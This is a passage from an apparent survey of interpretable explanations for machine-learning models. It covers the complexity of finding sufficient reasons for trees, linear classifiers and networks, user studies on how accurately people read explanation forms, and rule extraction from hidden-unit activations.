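| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
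| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the smallest number of features that can change the class? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How many inputs with these fixed values get a "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time. NP-complete problems have no known fast algorithm, though a proposed solution is quick to check. For problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed solution may be hard. #P is the counting version of NP, and theorists believe its complete problems are harder still.

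Networks are never easier than trees or linear classifiers, which agrees with the common belief. Which of those two is easier depends on the question.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for a linear classifier because each feature's contribution is separate from the others. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the example

5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄ − x₅ ≥ 5

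and an input where x₁, x₄ and x₅ are 1 and the others are 0. The sum is 6, so the answer is "yes". Changing x₁ would lower the sum by 5, changing x₃ would lower it by 3, and changing x₄ would lower it by 2. Changing x₂ or x₅ would raise it. We fix the features in this order until the answer is safe. With x₁ and x₃ fixed, the sum can still fall to 4, and with x₄ fixed as well it cannot fall below 6. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 1.

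A tree has no such order. To guarantee a "yes", the fixed features must block every path to a "no" leaf, which means their values must contradict at least one test answer on each of those paths. One feature may block several paths, and the best choice depends on which paths the other features block. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of features that blocks every path is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

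Counting the inputs that have an explanation's fixed values and get a "yes" is easier for a decision tree than for a linear classifier, which reverses the ranking. A tree's leaves don't overlap, so we can count the matching inputs at each "yes" leaf and add up the results. For a linear classifier, we have to count the combinations of weights that reach a threshold, which is a form of the knapsack problem. Dividing the count by the number of all inputs with the fixed values gives the precision of an explanation of "yes" when all inputs are equally likely.

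In practice this disadvantage of linear classifiers is small. Barceló and colleagues also show that exact counting is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, and that close approximation is fast in every case. Sampling can estimate precision for any model. By a standard bound that Subercaseaux and colleagues use, about 18,400 random inputs give the precision to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, whatever the size of the model. But sampling can't distinguish a precision of 1 from a precision of almost 1.

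### Questions about the whole model

The ranking changes again for explanations that cover all inputs. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set of features globally sufficient if its values alone determine the class of every input. Finding the smallest such set takes polynomial time for a tree and is coNP-complete for a linear classifier, whereas finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single decision is harder for the tree.

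The global question is easier for trees because there is only one minimal set of features to find. Bassan and colleagues prove that if two sets of features are both globally sufficient, so are the features they share. Removing features one at a time, in any order, therefore leads to the same minimal set. A single decision, by contrast, can have many minimal reasons. If the condition is that at least six of 11 features are true, an input with all 11 true has 462 of them. In the worst case, the number grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n features.

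For linear classifiers, the difficulty is that a small weight may or may not matter. Consider

4a + 6b + 10c + 14d + e ≥ 9,

where each feature is 0 or 1. The feature e can change the answer only if the other terms add up to exactly 8, and no combination of 4, 6, 10 and 14 does. So e never matters. If the constant is 11, then e matters whenever c is the only other feature present. Whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is hard when the numbers are large. Someone holding a linear constraint can therefore work out quite easily what settled one case, but may be unable to tell whether a feature plays any role at all.

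### Nearly sufficient reasons

Reasons with a guarantee can be long. McMillan's statistical explanations suggest shortening them by accepting a precision slightly below 1. Subercaseaux and colleagues show how much this can help with an example that has 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first feature has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the weighted sum must reach 1,250. For an input with every feature equal to 1, a sufficient reason needs the first feature and 250 of the others. If we fix only the first and let the others vary at random, about 500 of them will be 1, far more than the 250 required. The precision of this one-feature explanation is above 0.999999.

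That figure depends on each of the other features having a 50% chance of being 1. If that chance were 20%, about 200 of them would be 1 on average. The same explanation would then almost always be wrong, but the 251-feature explanation would still be right.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proves that lowering the required precision makes the search harder for decision trees. Finding a reason from which nothing can be dropped takes polynomial time if the reason must guarantee the decision, but no polynomial-time algorithm exists for a precision threshold below 1 unless P = NP.

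In one of their examples, a tree with three features answers "yes" except when exactly two are true, and we want to explain the "yes" for an input where all three are true, with a precision of at least 5/8. Fixing all three features gives a precision of 1. Freeing any one of them reduces it to 1/2, so a search that drops features one at a time stops and returns all three. But the empty explanation has a precision of 5/8, because five of the eight inputs get a "yes". Since fixing fewer features can raise the precision as well as lower it, a step-by-step search can miss a shorter explanation that is precise enough. The same risk applies to any method that judges statistical explanations one atom at a time, including McMillan's.

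Even near-optimal answers are out of reach for trees. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a proof by Kozachinskiy that, under a standard assumption, any fast algorithm will sometimes return explanations many times longer than necessary, even if the precision may vary slightly around the target. Their own contribution is to show that linear classifiers don't have this problem. The algorithm works as follows:

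1. Choose a target precision at random from a small interval around the requested value.
2. Rank the features by how much each one supports the decision, as in the five-feature example.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked features that reaches the target, estimating the precision by sampling at each step.

In the five-feature example, the top feature alone gives a precision of 1/2, the top two give 7/8, and the top three give 1. Because step 1 chooses the target at random, it is unlikely that any precision will be too close to the target for us to determine by sampling which is greater.

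The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but it also grows with the inverse squares of the permitted deviation in precision and the permitted risk of failure. For 500 features, a deviation of 0.1 and a failure risk of 1 percent, the formula requires over a hundred million samples at each of about nine steps. Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that even these settings require a lot of computation. Their result also assumes yes-or-no features that are independent and equally likely to be true or false, so it doesn't yet cover the running example or a table of medical data.

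### Languages for asking questions

If the ranking depends so much on the question, one can study a whole language of questions. Arenas and several co-authors have worked on such query languages, in which a user states what kind of explanation they want and a general procedure finds it. A query language differs from an explanation language because its logic specifies which explanations qualify, while the explanations themselves are still conjunctions of fixed values or complete inputs.

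Their starting point was FOIL, a first-order logic, meaning a logic with "for all" and "there exists". Its variables stand for partial inputs, where some features have values and others are left open. It has only two basic relations. Pos(x) means that x is a complete input that the model classifies as "yes", and x ⊆ y means that y keeps all the values fixed in x and may fix more. The condition that x guarantees a "yes" is then

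for all y, if x ⊆ y and y is complete, then Pos(y).

From this, a user can define a sufficient reason, and then a minimal one, by adding that no smaller part of it is sufficient.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2024), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, found that FOIL can't express "the sufficient reason with the fewest features", because it can't compare the number of features in unrelated sets. They also found that some of its other queries are far harder than NP-complete problems, even when the model is a decision tree. They therefore added a relation that compares the number of fixed features, and restricted how queries may use "for all" and "there exists". The resulting language includes an operator for finding the smallest or otherwise best explanation. Answering a query in this language takes a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver.

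Users can also combine conditions, for example to ask for a reason that two applicants share or a second reason that differs from one already found. The prototype handled trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features in seconds. Queries on a 500-leaf tree that recognized one digit in black-and-white images showed that adding a single white pixel to an image of a 3 was enough to change the classification, while inverting every pixel in an image of an 8 did not change it.

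*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach beyond trees. A fixed query in its new language needs only a fixed number of SAT calls for any kind of model where one can check in polynomial time whether a partial input guarantees a class. Linear classifiers meet this condition, by the result of Barceló and colleagues in the table above, so they have the same upper limit as trees. ReLU networks don't meet it unless P = NP. This supports a division between networks and the two simpler forms, but it doesn't rank trees against linear constraints. The language also doesn't cover counting or precision, where trees have the advantage.

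### Ease of computation as evidence of ease of understanding

Barceló and colleagues present their work as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common beliefs about interpretability, and don't claim that the measure is the right definition. It is still reasonable to take the measure seriously, because if no fast algorithm can find the smallest reason in a large tree, a person reading the tree is unlikely to find it either. A hardness result therefore limits what any reader can learn from a large enough explanation of that form. In the subset-sum example, the role of e is hard for a reader to see for the same reason that it is hard to compute.

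However, hardness results describe how computation grows with problem size, and the explanations people read are small. A tree with six levels has at most 64 leaves, and a computer can find its smallest sufficient reasons instantly. Even for large problems, the worst case may be rare. Marques-Silva calls it a misconception that NP-hard problems are unsolvable in practice, and points out that SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. In the two results on explaining simple models, the tree queries are hard in theory but took seconds, while the polynomial-time algorithm for linear classifiers already takes a lot of computation at 500 features.

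Some of the rankings are also implausible as measures of how easy a model is to understand. Bassan and colleagues find that checking global sufficiency is coNP-complete for both linear classifiers and ReLU networks, so hidden layers make no difference by this measure. Yet few people would conclude that a list of weights is as opaque as a deep network. Deciding whether a feature is necessary for a network's decision takes only polynomial time, since it is enough to change that feature and run the network again, but this doesn't make the network any less opaque.

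Another problem with the argument from hardness is that a computer can do the searching. It can look for the smallest reason, however long that takes, and the reader sees only the result, such as a conjunction of three atoms. How hard an explanation is to find therefore has no bearing on how hard it is to read. The reader has to apply the explanation, usually by predicting the output for a new input. Complexity theory can't rank the forms on that task, because following a path, adding up a weighted sum and running an entire network all take polynomial time. A computer does each of them in a fraction of a second, but a person can only follow a path or add up a short weighted sum.

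## Which forms do people read correctly?

A person who has read an explanation correctly can use it, for example, to predict what the network will do with a new input or to work out whether changing one feature would alter a decision. Researchers test explanations by asking people such questions and scoring their answers. They often also record how long people take, how confident they feel and which form they like best. Different forms can do best on different measures, so whether one form is easier to understand than another depends on what the study measured.

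### Measures of understanding

In the most direct test, people see an explanation and an input and must give the output. A "what if" question gives them an input with its output and asks whether a small change to the input would change the output. In the running example, the network answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, so (0.8, 0.7) gets a "yes". If x₁ drops to 0.4, a reader with the linear constraint calculates a sum of 1.1 and correctly answers "yes". For a reader with the box x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5, the correct response is "I can't tell", because the new input fails the first bound and the box gives no answer for inputs outside it. Someone who treats the failed bound as a "no" has misread the explanation, but a test that offers only "yes" and "no" can't detect that mistake.

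People can make up for a difficult explanation by working more slowly, so a harder explanation may take them longer to use without making them less accurate. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 150 people in each, on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. People took longer over more complex decision sets, but Lage and colleagues found no significant link between complexity and accuracy. They might have found one if people had been in a hurry.

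Confidence depends partly on habit. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) compared ways of laying out rules on a page. In the standard layout, conditions on the same feature don't line up from one rule to the next. The paper's predictions before the experiment were that people would be slowest with this layout but most confident in it, because it was familiar, and that accuracy would hardly differ. These predictions are compatible with each other, but they aren't experimental results.

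People can also prefer the form they use less well. Halverson (1993), in *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables*, had 30 undergraduates write both forms over eight weeks. After four weeks, their tables covered the possible cases more consistently than their rules. After eight weeks, their rules were more complete and more correct, yet they preferred the tables. Writing a rule is a different skill from reading one, so this is weak evidence about which form is better for explanations. But it shows that a few weeks of practice can change which form people handle better, and most experiments on reading last less than an hour.

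### Tables, trees and oblique rules

Only one of these experiments included rules with linear constraints. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules and oblique rules. The propositional rules correspond roughly to conjunctions of bounds, and the oblique rules to conjunctions of linear constraints. The participants were 51 graduate business students with no experience of any of the four forms. In credit-scoring problems, they had to classify a case, check whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and decide whether two classifiers were equivalent.

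According to the abstract, decision tables did significantly better than the other forms on accuracy, response time and confidence, and participants also voted them the easiest to use. The abstract gives no scores and doesn't rank the other three forms, so it supports the claim that people read tables better than oblique rules, but not that they read oblique rules worse than trees or ordinary rules.

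The tables were "single-hit", which means that every input matches exactly one entry. A decision tree can always be rewritten this way. For the running example, the tree from the earlier sections becomes:

| | x₂ < 0.25 | 0.25 ≤ x₂ < 0.75 | x₂ ≥ 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁ < 0.5** | no | no | yes |
| **x₁ ≥ 0.5** | no | yes | yes |

This table uses the same bounds as the tree and gives the same answers, so the advantage of tables over trees in the experiment probably came from the layout rather than from what each form can express. A reader can find the right cell without following branches, and can see at a glance that a higher x₂ never turns a "yes" into a "no".

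But a table needs an entry for every combination of intervals unless some can be merged. This one has six entries, while the tree has four leaves. With ten features and two intervals for each, a full table has 1,024 entries, while a tree can stop testing features as soon as the answer is determined. The advantage of tables may well disappear as the number of features grows.

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, considers the study of limited use because its examples were extremely simple and all its participants were business students. *RuleMatrix* (2018) notes that other studies disagree about tables, and that earlier studies always presented rules as plain text, whereas a tree is easy to draw as a diagram. An experiment that finds trees easier than rules may therefore have measured the advantage of diagrams over text.

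### Trees and weighted sums

Slack and colleagues provide the clearest figures on trees and linear models. They gave each of 1,000 people recruited online three models: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network with one hidden layer of three units. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, so answering "yes" when the probability is at least 0.5 amounts to checking one linear constraint.

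The features were meaningless letters with made-up values, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. Each model had learned one of four artificial data sets, with two, three or five features, and classified its test data perfectly. Participants first calculated the output for one input. They then had to give the output after a change to one feature, with their earlier calculations on the screen but no fields for repeating them. The results below are for the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly:

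| Model | Output correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50 percent on either question, so these scores overstate how many participants worked out the answer. If everyone either worked it out or guessed, the share who worked it out is twice the accuracy, minus one. For the first question, that share is 54 percent for trees, 27 percent for logistic regression and 20 percent for networks. For "what if" questions about networks, accuracy was not distinguishable from chance.

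People did significantly better with trees than with logistic regression on both questions. They also did better with logistic regression than with the networks on the "what if" question, but the difference on the first question was not significant. Slack and colleagues suggest that this may be because they presented logistic regression and the networks in almost the same way, as a worksheet of multiplications and additions.

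The worksheet probably made the linear models harder than necessary. After adding up the weighted features, participants had to calculate

1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

and compare the result with 0.5. The formula gives at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least 0, so they could have skipped it and looked at the sign of the total. A linear constraint written as "total ≥ 0" requires no exponentials. Someone who isn't used to negative exponents could do all the multiplications correctly and still get the answer wrong at the last step.

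Slack and colleagues' choice of data probably made the trees longer. They rotated three of the four data sets, which normally produces sloping boundaries, and a tree whose tests are bounds on single features has to approximate a slope in steps. In their example tree, which uses only two features, one input passes through five tests and another through ten. People still read the trees more accurately than the linear models.

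### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations in a calculation predicts how well people do. To follow a tree, a computer looks up a value at each node, checks whether the node is a leaf and, if it isn't, compares the value with a constant. The path with five tests takes 17 operations and the one with ten takes 32. Nodes off the path don't count, because the computer never visits them.

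People took longer when a model required more operations, for all three kinds of model, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations for trees, but there was no clear trend for logistic regression or networks, possibly because their number of operations varied less. The counts for logistic regression and networks also didn't overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a long calculation from the effect of an unfamiliar kind of model. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations.

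The number of operations is a better measure than the size of the whole model when the task is to classify one input, but it ignores how hard each operation is for people. Multiplying −218 by 0.2 and checking whether −218 is below −80 each count as one operation, though most people would find the comparison much easier. A decision tree path with ten comparisons could take more operations than a linear constraint with three features and still be quicker to read.

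Slack and colleagues also mention an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on linear models with either two or eight features. People predicted a model's output best when they could see its internal calculations. This supports showing readers the weights, but the experiment compared visible calculations with hidden ones, not with trees or boxes. A sum that people can follow with two terms also takes four times as many multiplications with eight.

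### Trees, rules and weights

Rules and trees can contain the same bounds, so a comparison between them mainly tests how the bounds fit together. In a rule list, the reader goes through the rules from the top and uses the first one that applies. The tree for the running example is equivalent to this list:

1. If x₂ ≥ 0.75, answer "yes".
2. Otherwise, if x₁ < 0.5, answer "no".
3. Otherwise, if x₂ ≥ 0.25, answer "yes".
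4. Otherwise, answer "no".

It is easy to classify an input with the list but harder to use one of its rules as an explanation, because each rule applies only where the earlier ones have failed. The third rule contains only x₂ ≥ 0.25, but its full condition is x₁ ≥ 0.5 and 0.25 ≤ x₂ < 0.75. In a tree, the path to a leaf shows all the conditions that lead there.

Bastani and colleagues tested their extracted trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. For a random forest that predicts diabetes, they compared a 31-node tree with a rule list displayed as a short if-then-else program. The questions went beyond classifying an input, with some asking how a patient's features would have to change for the prediction to change and others asking for subgroups of patients with a high risk. Participants skipped a question if they couldn't answer it within a minute or two. Bastani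 and colleagues conclude that people understood the trees at least as well as the rule lists and decision sets. The trees also had much higher fidelity to the model than either alternative.

These participants could all program and had studied machine learning, so the results may not carry over to loan applicants or patients. Bastani and colleagues chose them because they wanted to help data scientists check their models.

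Allahyari and Lavesson asked people which of two models they found more understandable, and people favored trees over rules. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, describe their participants as 50 students, while Páez describes them as 100 non-expert users. Allahyari and Lavesson's study recorded opinions, and people may find a tree more understandable at first sight without being any better at using it.

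Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behavior more precisely with anchors than with LIME's linear explanations. With an anchor, a reader can check whether the condition holds for a new input and withhold a prediction if it doesn't. LIME's list of weights is not a predicate, so a reader can't tell from it whether a new input gets a "yes". The experiment therefore supports giving people a condition instead of weights. It didn't test bounds against linear constraints, because the linear explanations weren't conditions such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

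### Length and depth

Most algorithms designed to produce readable models keep them small, as measured by the number of leaves in a tree, conditions in a rule set or connections in a network. This assumes that smaller models are easier to understand. Piltaver and colleagues tested this assumption on trees with 3 to 11 leaves and two to four branches at each node. The trees classified animals as mammals, birds, fish and so on from properties such as whether they have feathers or lay eggs.

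In the first of four tasks, 69 people classified animals, and 52 of them went on to the other three. In the "explain" task, they had to say which of an animal's properties would have to change for a decision tree to put it in a different class, which would have to stay the same and which were irrelevant. In the third task, they checked whether a general statement about a class was consistent with a tree. In the "discover" task, they looked for an unusual property within a class, such as flightlessness in birds.

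| Task | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain how to change its class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover an unusual property | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The same kind of tree can be very easy to use for one task and quite difficult for another. Experience matters most on the difficult tasks. People with a doctorate in data mining answered 89 percent of the "discover" questions correctly, compared with 64 percent for students. On the "explain" questions, they answered 96 percent correctly and students 83 percent. The two groups did equally well when checking statements. An experiment in which people only classify inputs would miss most of this difference.

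The score for classifying animals is much higher than the 77 percent that Slack and colleagues found when people worked out a tree's output, but the studies differ in almost everything else. Piltaver and colleagues recruited researchers, university staff and students in computing, made everyone answer a practice question correctly before each task, and showed people how their performance compared with others'. They chose animals because they wanted a subject that everyone knew equally well, but someone who knows that animals that produce milk are mammals may not need the tree to classify one. The scores therefore don't show how people would do with a tree about unfamiliar features.

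The strongest influence was question depth, Piltaver and colleagues' term for the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to answer a question. They varied it while keeping the number of leaves and branches the same. In the classification task, people took significantly longer over deeper questions in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated them harder in 16 of 18. Accuracy stayed the same because nearly everyone got these questions right. More leaves also made questions slower to answer and harder, but only when the questions were not trivial.

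A large tree can be shallow. The tree with 49 tests that follows the diagonal of the running example to within 1 percent requires at most six of them for any input. If only question depth matters, a person could classify an input with this tree about as fast as with a much smaller tree of the same depth. That goes well beyond the evidence, since the largest tree in the experiment had 11 leaves. Someone who wants to understand the whole tree would also still have to read all 49 tests. Piltaver and colleagues propose measuring trees by a weighted sum of the depths of their leaves. If each leaf is weighted by the share of inputs that reach it, this sum is the average number of tests a reader has to apply.

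Their results don't show whether readers are misled by the redundant conditions that Izza and colleagues found on the paths of most trees. The "explain" task comes close to testing this, because participants had to identify irrelevant properties. But the number of clicks in a correct answer equaled the depth of the question, which suggests that the intended answer counted every test on the path as relevant, even if some were redundant. Participants who noticed a redundant test might therefore have lost marks for it.

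### Criticism of size as a measure

Piltaver and colleagues cite a position paper by Freitas for the objection that size is a poor substitute for comprehensibility. Minimizing size can also produce models that are too simple to be accurate or understandable. The smallest possible tree for the running example is a single leaf that always answers "yes". Anyone can apply it perfectly, but it is wrong half the time. A tree with the single test x₁ ≥ 0.5 is right three quarters of the time but leaves out x₂, so its readers would misunderstand the network, however quickly they could use the tree.

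An explanation can also be long because of the method that produced it. In a doctoral thesis on rule learning, Kliegr takes the rules from a standard algorithm, adjusts their numerical bounds, and removes the conditions and rules that then become unnecessary. On 22 data sets, this cut the total number of conditions by 53 percent on average, with about the same accuracy, so the longer rule sets contained a lot that a reader didn't need. This is a good reason to shorten an explanation whenever accuracy doesn't suffer, but it doesn't settle whether to shorten one further when accuracy would fall.

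Kliegr discusses limited evidence that some people misread the "and" in rules as "or". In everyday language, an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Someone who read x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5 this way would apply the rule to three quarters of the square instead of one quarter, and its precision would fall from 1 to 2/3. They would also think that adding a condition makes the rule cover more inputs, when it makes the rule cover fewer. Stating that all the conditions must hold should prevent this and adds only a few words.

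### Longer rules that seem more convincing

Research on whether people find rules plausible also challenges the idea that shorter is clearer. In an experiment Páez cites, Fürnkranz and colleagues asked 390 participants about rules of different lengths to learn how likely people are to accept a rule as an explanation of a prediction. About 3,000 judgments showed no strong preference for short rules, and in some subject areas people slightly preferred longer ones.

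One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a vaguer one that it implies. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, many participants thought a woman with a history of activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily a mistake, though. An extra condition can't make a conjunction more probable, but it can raise the rule's precision, which is the probability of the output given the conjunction. Adding x₂ ≥ 0.5 to x₁ ≥ 0.5 raises precision from 0.75 to 1 in the running example. An extra condition can also lower precision, as the redundant bound on x₁ does on one path of the small tree. People can't tell these cases apart by how convincing the rules seem. They need the precision figures,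 or enough examples to estimate them.

Finding a rule plausible is also different from understanding it. Fürnkranz and colleagues studied acceptance, but someone can accept a rule without being able to apply it, or apply it perfectly while doubting it. The physician who looked at the diabetes tree of Bastani and colleagues understood the test for nail infections but found it implausible, which helped expose the fault in the model. A method that preferred convincing-sounding conditions might have hidden the fault.

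The results on plausibility are compatible with those on time and accuracy, because a few extra conditions may make people more willing to accept an explanation while making it slower to use. Greater acceptance is attractive to someone who wants customers to accept decisions, but it is a risk for someone looking for errors in a network, because a longer rule may get less scrutiny than it deserves.

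### Reading explanations of a deep network

None of these experiments gave people boxes, linear constraints and trees as explanations of the same deep network. Huysmans and colleagues tested the widest range of forms, but as standalone classifiers. Slack and colleagues used tiny networks, which people had to run by hand. Bastani and colleagues tested trees that explained a random forest and a controller.

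This gap matters because reading a surrogate correctly is only part of predicting the network. The surrogate also has to match the network. Suppose a person reads a surrogate correctly with probability r, and the surrogate has fidelity f. With two classes, the person's answer agrees with the network's if they read correctly and the surrogate is right, or if they misread it and the surrogate is wrong. If these errors are independent, the probability of agreement is

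rf + (1 − r)(1 − f).

In the running example, the linear constraint has a fidelity of 100 percent and the small tree 87.5 percent. Slack and colleagues report that people read trees correctly 77 percent of the time and logistic regression 64 percent. If those accuracies apply here, a person would predict the network correctly about 70 percent of the time with the tree and 64 percent with the linear constraint. On these assumptions, a tree is more useful than an exact linear constraint as long as the tree's fidelity stays above about 75 percent.

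The result reverses if readers have a computer to do the arithmetic, or enough time and skill to check their own sums. They would then apply both forms almost perfectly, so only fidelity would matter. The linear constraint would give the right answer every time and the tree seven times out of eight. The advantage of trees in the experiment depends heavily on people doing calculations by hand that a computer could do for them, although a computer that only reports the answer would not help them understand how the features trade off.

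Real linear explanations are far longer than the ones that people have tried to read. Those of Labbaf and colleagues averaged 51 inequalities for the network that predicts heart attacks. If each inequality includes all 13 features, checking that a patient satisfies the explanation takes 663 multiplications. People in the experiment by Slack and colleagues failed on networks that took somewhat more than 100 operations. The interval explanations for the heart attack network averaged 9.3 terms, each needing only a comparison or two. Nobody has tested either kind on readers, but people seem very unlikely to check a case by hand more accurately with the linear explanations.

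## Does the choice of variables matter more than the form of the predicate?

A linear constraint becomes a bound when its weighted sum is treated as a single variable. In the running example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 becomes h ≥ 1, where h is a hidden unit. Anyone who knows the value of h can check this with one comparison, without computing the sum.

Changing the variables can remove most of the differences in length between the forms of predicate. For example, the condition "at least 6 of 11 features are true" takes 462 rules if the only variables are the features themselves, but one bound if the number of true features is also a variable.

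Replacing a linear constraint with a bound on a new variable doesn't shorten the whole explanation, because the explanation must also define the variable. For example, "h ≥ 1, where h = x₁ + x₂" is longer than "x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1". A new variable is useful when one definition serves many explanations, or when readers already know what the variable means. Doctors can easily understand "body mass index ≥ 30", even though it is a nonlinear constraint on weight and height.

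If any variable is allowed, even a simple predicate can score perfectly without explaining anything. For example, the network's output is also a variable, so "the score for 'yes' is at least 0" is a single bound with precision 1 and recall 1. Precision, recall and length therefore can't show whether a vocabulary is good, because that depends on what the reader knows about the variables.

### Patterns of active units

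In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) use a very simple vocabulary for hidden units. Each atom is the condition that a unit is on or off, which is a bound on that unit with the constant fixed at 0. An explanation is a conjunction of atoms that guarantees the class. Gopinath and colleagues chose these atoms because they are easy to compute and mathematically simple, which is much the same reason McMillan chose bounds. They left other constants and linear combinations of units to future work.

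Their example network has two features and two hidden layers:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b₁ = ReLU(0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂), b₂ = ReLU(0.1a₂ − 0.5a₁)

The output is class 1 when b₁ > b₂. The first-layer pattern "a₁ on, a₂ off" is sufficient for this, because it makes b₁ positive and b₂ 0. In terms of the features, this pattern is x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, a conjunction of linear constraints.

In the second layer, one atom is enough. For b₁ to be on, a₁ must be greater than 0.4a₂, and for b₂ to be on, a₁ must be less than 0.2a₂, so they are never on together. The output is therefore class 1 exactly when b₁ is on. Translating that atom into features takes two cases:

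- If a₂ is off, the condition is x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.
- If a₂ is on, the condition is 3x₁ > 7x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0.

If both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first-layer pattern has a recall of 7/12 and the single second-layer atom has a recall of 1.

This holds more generally. A pattern describes a polytope if, for every unit it mentions, it also fixes all the earlier units that feed into it. A pattern that mentions only units in a later layer describes a union of polytopes, one for each combination of earlier states that can occur with it. The formula gets shorter and covers more inputs, but the region it describes becomes harder to picture. (The two pieces in the example happen to fit together into one convex region, but usually they don't.)

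Gopinath and colleagues find patterns in two ways. One starts from a single input and constrains every unit to the state it takes on that input. It then drops these constraints one layer at a time, beginning with the last layer, until a verifier finds that the class could change. It restores the constraints on the layer it just dropped and tries to remove them one unit at a time. The result is a polytope in which no remaining constraint on that layer can be dropped without allowing the class to change.

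The other method needs far fewer verifier queries. It runs the network on a large data set, records which units in one layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the class from those states. Each path that makes no mistakes on the data gives a candidate pattern, and the verifier checks the candidates that cover the most inputs. If a check fails, the method adds atoms to the pattern and checks it again.

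On a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten units, half of the 22 polytope patterns held for at most 19 images, and one that fixed all 100 units held for a single image. But a pattern on six units in the seventh layer covered 5,145 images of the digit 6, and another covered 5,333 images of 0. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so both have a recall of almost 0.9. McMillan's explanations in a hidden layer reached a recall of 0.123, but they used units that each depended on a small patch of the image, whereas the seventh of ten layers is much closer to the output.

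A short pattern may have to become longer before it can be proved to guarantee an output. Gopinath and colleagues also studied a network for ACAS XU, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. One pattern in the network's fifth layer covered about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs, all with the output "clear of conflict". To prove that the pattern guarantees this output, they had to strengthen it until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units.

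The strengthened pattern was still useful for automated verification. A direct proof that all inputs in a certain region get "clear of conflict" took 31 minutes. Proving separately that the region implies the pattern and that the pattern implies the output took seven minutes in total. The pattern played the role of an interpolant in verification, where it doesn't matter whether anyone can read it.

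To give people explanations in terms of the input features, Gopinath and colleagues used linear programming to fit boxes inside the polytopes. The boxes gave statements about the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and experts on the system confirmed some of these as valid and previously unknown. So the hidden units helped to find the regions, but the experts judged explanations that were conjunctions of bounds on familiar quantities.

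### Rules over activations

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) allows any constant in a bound on a hidden unit and adds a step that gives each bound a meaning. It measures how well a bound separates a class by its purity, which is the share of the class that satisfies the bound plus the share of other inputs that don't. A bound that is always true scores 1 and a perfect one scores 2. In the running example, x₁ ≥ 0.5 scores 1.5 for "yes" and h ≥ 1 scores 2.

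The method has five steps:

1. For each unit in a chosen layer and each class, find the constant with the highest purity.
2. Keep the units with the highest purity for each class. The bounds on them are the "hidden predicates".
3. Record which hidden predicates are true for each example of the class. Every distinct combination becomes a conjunction, and "or" joins the conjunctions into a rule for the class.
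4. Train a decision tree to shorten the rule.
5. Ground the hidden predicates, which means relating each one to something in the input.

For tables of numbers, grounding can be as simple as training another decision tree to predict from the features when a hidden predicate is true. Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic on four data sets with CGXplain, an earlier method for extracting rules from networks:

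| Data set | Fidelity, NeuroLogic | Fidelity, CGXplain | Conjunctions, NeuroLogic | Conjunctions, CGXplain | Average length, NeuroLogic | Average length, CGXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 92.7% | 94.7% | 5.8 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 21.8 |
| Breast cancer, tumor type | 92.0% | 89.1% | 3.6 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 27.8 |
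| Telescope signals | 90.8% | 91.5% | 6.0 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

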